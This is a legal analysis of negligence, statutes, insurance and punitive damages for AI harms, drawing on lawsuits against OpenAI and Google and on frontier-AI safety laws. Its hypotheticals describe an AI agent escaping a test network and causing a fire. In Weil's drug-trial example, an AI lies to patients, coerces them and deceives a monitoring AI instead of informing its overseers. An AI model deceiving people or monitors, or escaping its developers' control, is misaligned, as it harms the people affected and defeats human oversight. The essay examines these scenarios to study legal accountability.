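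The families don't have the scope problem that the clean-up plaintiff would face with the $40 million facility, because staff saw a danger of gun violence and gun violence followed. It is less clear that calling the police would have been a small burden. One call takes almost no effort, but a company that reported every flagged account would also bring police to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers who meant no harm. On Perry's argument, a court should count the harm to them as part of the burden. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. If its own reviewers did urge a report, though, the families can name a narrower precaution, which is to report the accounts that trained staff want reported.

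By November there were 41 suits, including ones by the provincial government and the local school district, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and that the company is not a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect people a patient might hurt, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It also said that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That could help if OpenAI had a duty only toward identifiable victims. It would help much less on scope of liability, because under section 29 the harm need only be of the same general type. If the province and the school district are suing for money they spent after the shooting, they have a separate problem, since a court may treat it as pure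 economic loss.

OpenAI has made a similar argument in federal court about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### The account flagged for mass-casualty weapons

*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, comes closest to a skipped catastrophe safeguard followed by an ordinary injury. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT deepened her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports to humiliate her. According to the part of her complaint reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut down his account. A member of the safety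 staff reviewed the account the next day, decided the shutdown was a mistake and restored it. In November she reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

If she names the shutdown as the untaken precaution, OpenAI can argue that the safeguard was meant to prevent mass killing and that stalking is a different type of harm. She can answer that the reviewer could see conversations naming people he was targeting, including her. If a jury believes that, the danger to her was one reason restoring the account was careless, just as the warnings to the bus company in *Hill v. Damm* widened the risks it had to guard against.

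She can avoid that dispute by basing her claim on OpenAI's failure to act on her November report, which concerned only the stalking and would have taken little effort to investigate. But acting on the report would have prevented only what he did afterwards. To recover for the harassment between August and November, she must rely on OpenAI's having restored the account or failed to warn her. The precaution that best avoids the scope dispute therefore covers less of her injury, much as the bargee's absence in *Carroll Towing* contributed to the sinking but not to the propeller damage.

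Edelson PC, which also represents Doe and the Raines, does not describe arguing in any of these cases that OpenAI was careless because it risked a catastrophe that never happened. The firm's suit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas could more easily support an argument of that kind. His father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport before he died by suicide. A court deciding whether Google should have interrupted those conversations could count the danger to strangers near the airport, though the danger to Gavalas himself seems reason enough.

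### Rulings through early December 2026

None of the reported rulings in these suits decides breach or scope of liability. The earlier case that got furthest was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let design and warning claims proceed in May 2025. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In San Francisco, the state court has coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* (2026) explains that plaintiffs in four of them also base negligence claims on criminal statutes, mainly California's ban on encouraging suicide. As of December 1, the families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI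 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

One procedural ruling suggests how courts may separate types of harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to throw out the federal suit as a duplicate, and he refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused his. He was deciding only whether both suits could proceed, but he separated two types of harm that came out of the same delusions and conversations. A developer that wants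 a narrow description of the risk would ask a court to make the same distinction.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge litigation, set a December 17 hearing on OpenAI's request to move it to British Columbia. If she grants the request, a Canadian court would decide whether OpenAI was careless.

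## Catastrophe statutes and company safety policies as evidence in ordinary suits

The ChatGPT plaintiffs who base negligence claims on criminal statutes are arguing negligence per se. A court that accepts this argument treats the violation of the statute as proof of breach, so the plaintiff does not have to show that a precaution was worth its cost. The workers at the burned plant would like to make the same argument, because the cost of containment is the weak point in their case. Three states have recently passed laws about AI catastrophes, and the laboratory may have broken one of them.

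### When a broken statute proves breach

Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which the American Law Institute published in 2010, requires that the statute be "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes" and that the victim belong to the class of people it was meant to protect.

Lawyers often trace these conditions to *Gorris v. Scott*, an 1874 English case (Yowell, *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards*, 1997). A shipowner carried the plaintiff's sheep without the pens required by law, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. The court assumed that pens would have saved them but still ruled for the shipowner. Chief Baron Kelly wrote that Parliament had passed the Act "merely for sanitary purposes", to stop sick animals from infecting others (judgment reproduced by the ICLR, a publisher of English law reports). The court made the comparison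 that section 29 requires, but it took the relevant risks from the statute's purpose.

The usual justification for negligence per se comes from the law professor Ezra Thayer, who argued in 1914 that a reasonable person does not break the law. Yowell describes critics who reply that a legislature may set a small fine for some conduct without meaning to expose anyone to ruinous damages. That objection fits the AI laws well, because a developer's first violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, whereas the fire at the plant cost $100 million.

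The effect of a violation also depends on the state. In most states it establishes breach unless the defendant has a recognized excuse, but some treat it as a presumption that the defendant can rebut, and others only as evidence. Of the three states with AI laws, New York generally treats the violation of a state safety statute as negligence in itself, California presumes negligence, and Illinois lets the defendant answer by showing that it acted reasonably.

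### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Its requirement to write and follow a safety framework does not begin until 2028.

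The three laws share most of their text. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also report serious incidents and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. Only Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

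A risk is catastrophic under these laws only if it could cause very large losses in a single incident. The thresholds in the table come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Threshold for people | Threshold for property | Private suits |
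|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" in damage or loss | No clause on suits by injured people; only the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property" | Creates no private right of action |
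| Illinois SB 315 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than $1,000,000,000 in damage to, or loss of, property" | Creates no private right of action |

The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

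A private right of action is a claim that a statute itself gives to an injured person. New York and Illinois decline to create one, but the workers already have a negligence claim and would use the statute only to prove breach. All three laws also provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". California's consumer privacy law bars people from using violations of it as the basis for a private suit under any other law, but SB 53 contains no such clause. In New York or Illinois, the laboratory could still argue that negligence per se would allow the private suits that the legislature chose not to create, and some judges would probably agree.

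### Whether the workers could use a violation

Suppose the laboratory is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has promised in its framework to test agents only on a sealed network. The laboratory then saves $40 million by not sealing the network, an agent escapes, and the plant burns. The laboratory has violated SB 53, because a developer must comply with its own framework, and the violation caused the fire. Most other violations, such as a late report or an incomplete web page, would not help the workers' suit because they seldom cause a fire.

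The workers are members of the public, whom the legislature wanted to protect. It is harder to show that the fire is the type of accident the legislature wanted to prevent. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a $100 million fire that injures a dozen people is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The laboratory would argue that the workers, like the owner of the sheep, suffered a harm the statute was not meant to prevent.

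The workers can reply that the threshold concerns the size of the harm, not its type. A fire started by an escaped agent is much like a small version of what the legislature feared, whereas drowning is nothing like a mild case of an infectious disease. They can add that SB 53 requires developers to report any loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury, so the legislature had individual victims in mind.

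The laboratory probably has the better argument. The legislature used the threshold to separate the risks a framework must address from those it may ignore, and a court would take away most of the threshold's effect if it treated the number as a matter of degree. The provision about single injuries concerns reporting, and the laboratory broke a different duty. Most people with ordinary injuries will therefore be unable to prove breach by pointing to one of these laws. A person hurt in an incident that injures sixty people could do so, even if her own injury is minor.

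Even if a plaintiff meets both conditions, the defendant may have an excuse. Under section 15 of the *Restatement*, a defendant that used reasonable care in trying to comply is not negligent. A laboratory that built the sealed network but overlooked a flaw would rely on this, and the jury would again have to decide whether it had been careful. Courts can also decline to adopt a statute as the standard of care. The second *Restatement* left that choice to judges, though Yowell notes that they were expected to refuse only occasionally, for example when a statute was obsolete.

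A statute may still influence the court's own judgment about care. In a later *Iowa Law Review* article, Geistfeld argues that lawyers focus too much on a statute's purpose, and that a statute matters when it rests on a policy decision relevant to the tort claim. The legislatures of California and New York both declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A court could read this as support for Porat's view that care should match all foreseeable risks, including catastrophe. But the legislatures did not decide that any particular safeguard was worth its cost, so the workers would still have to prove P and L.

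### What a company's own documents can prove

The laboratory's files may contain the numbers the workers need. Suppose its risk team wrote, before the budget decision, that containment would reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1.5 in 10,000 to 0.5 in 10,000. If the loss is $1 trillion, that reduction of 1 in 10,000 gives the $100 million in the running example. A memo that estimated only the total risk would be less useful, because the formula uses the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. An estimate could also favor the laboratory, if it put the reduction below the break-even point of about 1 in 33,000.

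Published policies are better evidence of a catastrophe's size than of its probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will track and guard against its models' most dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version describes severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That range is too wide to settle the laboratory's case. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total expected loss is $30 million if the catastrophe would cause a loss of $200 billion, and $60 million if it would cause a loss of $500 billion. Only the lower figure excuses the laboratory.

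Company safety policies are better evidence that a danger was foreseeable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models might be. A company that has published plans for keeping its agents under control would struggle to persuade a jury that nobody could have expected one to escape.

Internal estimates are also easier to admit in court than expert ones. A plaintiff's expert must normally convince the judge that his method is reliable before he can give jurors a probability, and few methods for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe would pass that test. The rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it without meeting the test. The laboratory could still argue that one engineer's guess was not the company's view or that the figure was not a serious forecast.

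The new laws should produce more of these documents. SB 53 normally requires a developer to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If the developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, and a plaintiff could use those reasons to show why the company dropped a safeguard. In Illinois, the auditor must report any material departures from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The states exempt many of the confidential filings from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can ask a court to order the company to produce its own copies.

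### Why a company's rule is not the legal standard

Most courts let jurors consider a defendant's violation of its own safety rule, but the rule does not replace the standard of reasonable care, because a company may promise more than the law requires. If every broken promise counted as a breach of duty, a cautious company would be worse off than a careless competitor. Virginia's courts go further and generally exclude a defendant's private rules when a plaintiff offers them to prove the standard of care.

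A company cannot lower the standard of care by adopting a weak safety policy. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry could lag behind what reasonable care required. A laboratory that follows its own safety framework exactly can therefore still fail to use reasonable care.

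SB 53 complicates this distinction because it turns a company's own rule into a legal duty, but only the attorney general can collect a penalty for breaking it. In an injury suit, the workers would have to satisfy the two conditions of section 14 before the violation alone could establish breach. If they cannot, the rule is still evidence that the laboratory knew about the danger and thought the safeguard practical.

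### Whether the jury would hear about extinction

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. State courts apply similar rules. A memo about human extinction clearly risks unfair prejudice in a suit over one person's injury, because jurors might punish the company for frightening them. Executives' public statements about catastrophe pose the same problem.

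The value of the evidence depends on which safeguard the plaintiff names. OpenAI's assessments of biological weapons would prove little in the Raines' suit, because the safeguards the Raines want concern self-harm, and a judge should probably exclude the assessments. The plant workers need the laboratory's estimates to justify the $40 million safeguard, so the judge's ruling on whether to admit those estimates could decide their case.

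The judge must also decide whether the estimates are relevant, and the scholars' disagreement about breach affects the answer. A judge who shares Porat's view would find them relevant, while one who follows Zipursky could exclude them as irrelevant without considering prejudice.

A judge who thinks the estimates are relevant but inflammatory need not exclude them. She could have the lawyers refer to "large-scale harm", admit the figures without the memo's more lurid passages, or try damages separately so that talk of extinction does not inflate the award. These measures would not help jurors decide whether 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable estimate.

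### Whether companies would stop writing risks down

Defendants can argue that using these documents against them would discourage honest risk assessment. Suppose two laboratories skip the same safeguard, but only one has asked its staff to estimate the danger. Plaintiffs could use that estimate against it. A lawyer for a third laboratory might then suggest that its engineers discuss probabilities by phone, write "low" instead of a figure, or send their memos through the legal department in the hope of making them privileged. The lawyer could cite the Pinto case, in which the jury found Ford negligent despite arithmetic that favored the company. SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to keep their frameworks vague, because they are less likely to violate a framework that commits them to little.

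American evidence law generally bars a plaintiff from proving negligence by showing that the defendant improved its safety measures after the accident, partly because legislators and judges do not want to discourage improvements. The laboratory could therefore tighten its framework after the fire without conceding that the old one was careless.

Plaintiffs can reply that a laboratory gains little by staying silent. The court asks what a reasonable laboratory would have known, so a company that refuses to study an obvious danger does not escape liability for it. A company with no records also has trouble proving that it weighed the risk carefully. The system itself is evidence too. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, and a developer cannot hide a missing safeguard by leaving it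 out of a memo. The new laws also require developers to write frameworks and summaries.

The reply gives good reason to think companies will keep records, but less reason to think the records will contain numbers. None of the three laws requires a developer to state the probability of a catastrophe. A company that writes a vague framework risks a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation, and only if the state objects, while a precise estimate could cost it $100 million in a single suit. Courts need such estimates to count the catastrophe, but companies may write fewer of them if plaintiffs can use them as evidence.

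A legislature could protect the estimates with a privilege, as most states do for hospital doctors' reviews of one another's mistakes. Engineers might then write more candidly, and regulators could still read the figures. But the workers could not use the figures in court, and would probably have no other way to prove the $100 million expected loss their case depends on.

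## Why paying only for ordinary injuries underdeters catastrophe

Suppose the workers overcome all these obstacles. The judge lets them use the laboratory's own estimates, the jury counts the catastrophe and finds a breach, and the court rejects the argument that fire was outside the risk. The laboratory pays $100 million. When its managers plan the next budget, they still compare $40 million a year for containment with $10 million a year in expected damages for fires. Over a decade without containment, they would save $400 million and pay about $100 million in damages. Managers who cared only about money would leave the network unsealed, even though they would expect to lose the next suit.

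This result does not depend on the particular figures. Counting the catastrophic risk changes the finding on breach only when containment costs more than the expected damage from fires, and in those cases paying for the fires is always cheaper than buying containment. Counting the risk therefore lets the injured workers recover damages but does not by itself give the laboratory a reason to buy containment.

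### A catastrophe larger than the company

A laboratory that caused a catastrophe would also be sued for it. If it could pay the whole $1 trillion, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe would add $100 million a year to its expected liability, well above what containment costs. But if the laboratory and everything it owns are worth $200 billion, its victims cannot collect more than that, so the risk of catastrophe adds only $20 million a year. With the $10 million for fires, the laboratory expects to pay $30 million a year, $10 million less than containment costs.

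The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this difficulty in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court awards. It treats any harm larger than its assets as if it equaled its assets, so it may take too little care. Even very large companies can be judgment-proof, because the shareholders of a bankrupt company lose their shares but do not have to pay its remaining debts.

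| Most the laboratory could pay | Expected yearly liability for catastrophe | Total with fires | Does it pay to buy containment for $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 million | $11 million | No |
| $200 billion | $20 million | $30 million | No |
| $300 billion | $30 million | $40 million | It makes no difference |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $110 million | Yes |

The laboratory also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Suppose that an emergency shutdown system could not prevent the catastrophe but would limit the loss to $300 billion. At a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, the system would save the public $70 million a year on average, but it would save the $200 billion laboratory nothing, because the laboratory would be bankrupt either way. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor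 Gabriel Weil gives the example of a company whose system kills a million people. Once the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

Even the $20 million is probably too high. A catastrophe might itself destroy the laboratory's $200 billion in value, by wrecking the economy or killing its staff, and a court could not then collect it. Lenders with collateral would be paid before the victims, and there might be no working court to hear the claims.

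### What insurers will cover

Insurance does not solve the problem, because an insurer pays only up to a limit. If the laboratory had a $2 billion policy, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe would cost the insurer an expected $200,000 a year. An insurer that covered both ordinary injuries and catastrophe would cut the premium by about $10.2 million if the laboratory bought containment, far less than containment costs.

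AI companies already have trouble insuring much smaller losses. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance for emerging AI risks as its litigation might require. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026) reports that insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright suit. That settlement was 0.15 percent of the loss from the catastrophe in the running example.

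Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that Anthropic described the possible harm from a catastrophe as so great that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite it. Four advocacy groups filed the complaint against Anthropic and other AI companies in November 2026. It cites an amended version of the S-1 that Anthropic had filed the month before. An S-1 is the registration statement that a company gives US regulators before it first sells shares to the public.

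The paraphrase is fair, with two small qualifications. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the October filing, in which Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough "capacity or expertise" to provide the coverage. The groups mention only the scale of the harm, not the shortage of expertise, which insurers might remedy over time. They also present the statement as new that week, though IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) had already reported it from the original filing of October 26.

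The statement is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It gives no probability, and companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of in a filing like this, since investors may sue over one they left out. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic does not expect to be fully insured. Anthropic warned investors that gaps in its insurance could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses", but victims would bear any loss beyond what the company owns.

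*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. If victims could collect all of it, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss would cost the company about $13 million a year in expected liability. The company is worth more than its cash, but its shares would be worth much less after a catastrophe. The commentary also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for the money.

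### When a finding of breach still deters

Counting the catastrophe can change a company's behavior when the company would have to pay for more harm than the safeguard prevents. Suppose the measure that blocks outside connections and stops 70 percent of escapes costs $8 million, in a year when escapes cause other companies $10 million of expected damage. It prevents only $7 million of ordinary loss, so a court that ignored the catastrophe would find no breach. If the court counts the catastrophe and finds a breach, every victim can show that the measure would more likely than not have prevented the damage. Assuming the scope rule does not stop the victims, the company then expects to pay the full $10 million without the measure, so it will spend the $8 million. This effect is narrow because it disappears if the measure costs more than $10 million.

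Negligence also rewards a company for meeting the standard of care, because a careful defendant pays nothing even when harm occurs. Suppose, as in the risk team's memo, that containment would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1.5 in 10,000 to 0.5 in 10,000. Without containment, the $200 billion laboratory expects to pay $30 million a year for catastrophes and $10 million for fires, a total of $40 million, which equals the cost of containment. With containment, it expects to pay nothing under negligence and so saves the full $40 million. Under strict liability, it would still owe $10 million a year for the catastrophes that containment fails to prevent, so it would save only $30 million. Negligence can therefore deter a company that could not pay for the disaster it risks more strongly than strict liability does.

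A verdict may also damage the company's reputation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have a reason to dig through a developer's safety procedures and internal debates and to publicize what they find. He quotes a book on class actions that describes several studies in which companies feared this exposure more than the damages. In the running example, the laboratory saves $30 million a year by skipping containment, even after paying for fires. Since a fire happens about once in ten years, a verdict that cost the company $300 million in lost business, only 0.15 percent of its value, would cancel the saving.

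There are reasons to doubt this. The fire itself would do much of the damage to the laboratory's reputation, whatever a jury later decided about breach, and most suits settle before any verdict. One of the studies behind the claim concerns corporate fraud, which often hurts the people a company does business with. The laboratory's customers do not live next to the plant, so the fire would not hurt them. But they share the risk of catastrophe, and a trial that exposed a 1-in-10,000 estimate of that risk might worry them more than the fire. Even then, they may have no safer alternative if rival laboratories run the same risk.

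An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, avoids the calculation because a laboratory ordered to seal its network cannot choose to pay for fires instead. The four advocacy groups are asking for an injunction, not damages. The plant workers would find one harder to get, because a court would ask whether another fire was likely enough to justify an order. Even without an order, a laboratory that left its network open after losing one suit would risk punitive damages in the next, since a jury could find that reckless.

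### Whether tort law should wait for regulation

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that the main weakness of American liability law for AI is that it deters too little, because most of the expected harm lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He calls these risks uninsurable. A court could not enforce an award after such a disaster, because the award would bankrupt the company or the legal system would no longer function. He proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in suits over smaller harms.

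The running example fits the diagnosis because its invented figures put $100 million of the $110 million in expected loss into the catastrophe. If the catastrophe's probability were 1 in 100,000 a year, its expected loss would equal that from fires, and ordinary suits would reach half of the total. Weil's claim that catastrophes account for most of the expected loss is therefore a judgment about probabilities that nobody has measured. The judgment-proof problem exists even if that claim is wrong, because a company gives too little weight to any loss it could not pay, but the case for rebuilding liability law around the problem depends on the claim being right.

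Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung accept the problem, but in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) they conclude that tort law has an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". They would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and they see tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives. Damages cannot make a company guard against losses greater than its own value, and judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms. A regulator can order safeguards before anything goes wrong, while the company still has money to pay for them.

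They have other objections that would apply even to a company rich enough to pay. Cases take years and usually settle, so courts produce few rulings to guide developers. Liability's deterrent effect also depends on each company's own estimate of its risk, so the companies most eager to release a model may be those that wrongly think it safe. They still want to keep tort law alongside regulation, because it adapts case by case and gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

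Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that regulators need the same estimates. A regulator deciding whether to require a $40 million safeguard must estimate, at least implicitly, how much danger it removes before any system has failed, while a jury decides after a failure it can study. Weil also argues that rules are good at spreading existing safety methods but poor at making companies look for new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, so that companies need not wait for the courts. To deal with overconfident developers, he would require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get this insurance, or raise enough capital to insure itself, could not deploy the system.

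The insurance requirement runs into the difficulty that Anthropic described to investors. If insurers cannot cover the whole loss, a legislature that required full coverage would in effect ban the system, at least for developers that could not insure themselves. If it required only the coverage insurers can offer, the worst losses would remain uninsured. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected this, noting that insurers usually cap coverage and may find these risks impossible to insure. Weil would probably accept a ban on systems that nobody will insure. But an insurer might refuse to cover a safe system because it has no accident data.

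The regulation that would make tort law secondary is only partly in place. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require containment or any other specific safeguard, and a $1 million penalty would do little to deter a laboratory that saves $30 million a year by skipping containment. Ramakrishnan has also become more pessimistic about relying on suits alone. In his 2026 article, he defends negligence as the main form of AI liability but calls liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse", because it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

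Weil concedes that his approach fails if small disasters rarely come before large ones, because courts would then have few suits in which to charge for the risk. He was still defending strict liability, scaled insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, in a talk listed by the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Both sides agree that ordinary damages are not enough, but they disagree over whether courts and juries can price a catastrophe better than regulators can prevent one, and neither has much evidence from AI to support its answer.

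### The government as insurer of last resort

A government can insure losses that private companies will not. The United States already backs terrorism insurance and has agreed to pay some of nuclear operators' liabilities. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a similar program for AI and prefers it to the punitive damages Weil proposes, which Trout considers too uncertain a signal. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each model they train, based on its risk.

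In the running example, an accurate fee would be $100 million a year without containment and nothing with it, so the laboratory would buy containment. This would be true whether the company was worth $200 billion or $2 billion, as long as it could pay the fee. Trout points out that the proposal amounts to a tax on risk.

The fee is hard to set accurately. In the nuclear program, the government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure, so the fee gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. A respondent who expects most of the others to be honest then does best by being honest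 too. Because each developer would gain from a lower fee, the government could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, but honest experts can still be badly wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on that answer would be the same for a sealed laboratory and an unsealed one, which is the mistake he criticizes in the nuclear program. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards.

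Trout acknowledges that the government, too, would be unable to pay damages after an existential catastrophe. The program's only value in that case would be the fee, which the laboratory pays in advance. Weil opposes a different kind of government backing, modeled on the federal law that caps nuclear operators' liability, because he wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout's fee would partly meet that objection, since developers would pay for the risk beforehand, but only if the government could charge roughly the right amount.

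## Punitive damages as a charge for a near miss

Weil would charge developers for catastrophic risk when one of their systems injures somebody in a way that could easily have been much worse, which he calls a near miss or a warning shot. The developer would pay compensatory damages for the injury and punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked, because nobody could enforce an award after the catastrophe itself. Trout would instead charge developers before they train a model.

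Counting the unrealized catastrophe when judging breach helps the plaintiff prove carelessness. Weil would hold developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable, so jurors would consider the catastrophe only when they set the award. Courts have not adopted strict liability for AI, so for now the plant workers would have to prove breach first and then ask for punitive damages.

### The drug trial and the formula

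Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Too few patients volunteer. Instead of telling the people in charge, the system lies to patients, pressures them into taking part, and deceives a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred patients fall ill, each suffering $100,000 of harm. The system caused limited damage because its goal was narrow, but the people who deployed it could not have been sure beforehand that its goal would be narrow. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which comes to $20 million in punitive damages for each of the hundred patients.

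The general formula appears in a post Weil wrote for safety researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the conduct was expected to cause, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent. EA is the average of that measure over all ordinary injuries.

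For the laboratory that skips containment, N, the expected loss from the catastrophe, is $100 million a year. CT is $10 million a year, because a $100 million fire happens about once in ten years. If the plant burns, CP is $100 million. Fire is the only ordinary injury in the example, so EP equals EA and the punitive award is $1 billion. With a 1-in-10 chance of a fire each year, the laboratory expects to pay $100 million a year in punitive damages, which equals N.

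This calculation works only if CT is the harm expected beforehand. Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, and he uses it that way in his drug trial example. If the laboratory's jury used the harm done, CT and the punitive award would each be $100 million, and the laboratory would expect to pay $10 million a year, a tenth of the risk. Dividing by the harm that occurred gives the right charge only when the injury was certain to happen.

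The last fraction matters when a company causes several kinds of injury. Suppose that programming errors by the laboratory's agents also cause a $100 million loss about once in ten years, and that the usual fix for such errors has an EP of 0.2. CT is now $20 million and EA is 0.6. The laboratory would owe punitive damages of about $833 million for a fire and about $167 million for a programming error. It still expects to pay $100 million a year in punitive damages, but most of that is for fires, because guarding against escapes does more to prevent a catastrophe than fixing programming errors does.

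The fraction only divides up the charge. If a company caused only one ordinary injury, with an EP of 0.01, EP would still equal EA and the victims would collect for the entire catastrophe. A court would have to decide beforehand whether the injury is closely enough connected with the catastrophe to justify any charge. Weil intends the award for cases in which guarding against the injury would tend to reduce the larger risk, but the formula sets no minimum EP.

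To estimate N, he would have evaluators list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If both chances are 1 in 100, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000, as in the running example. The total would be a minimum, since evaluators would miss some possibilities.

### How large an award changes the budget

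The table assumes that nobody could collect anything from the laboratory after a catastrophe.

| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensatory damages | Punitive award after a fire | Expected yearly liability, including compensation | Is containment worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | No |
| 1 | $100 million | $20 million | No |
| 3 | $300 million | $40 million | It breaks even |
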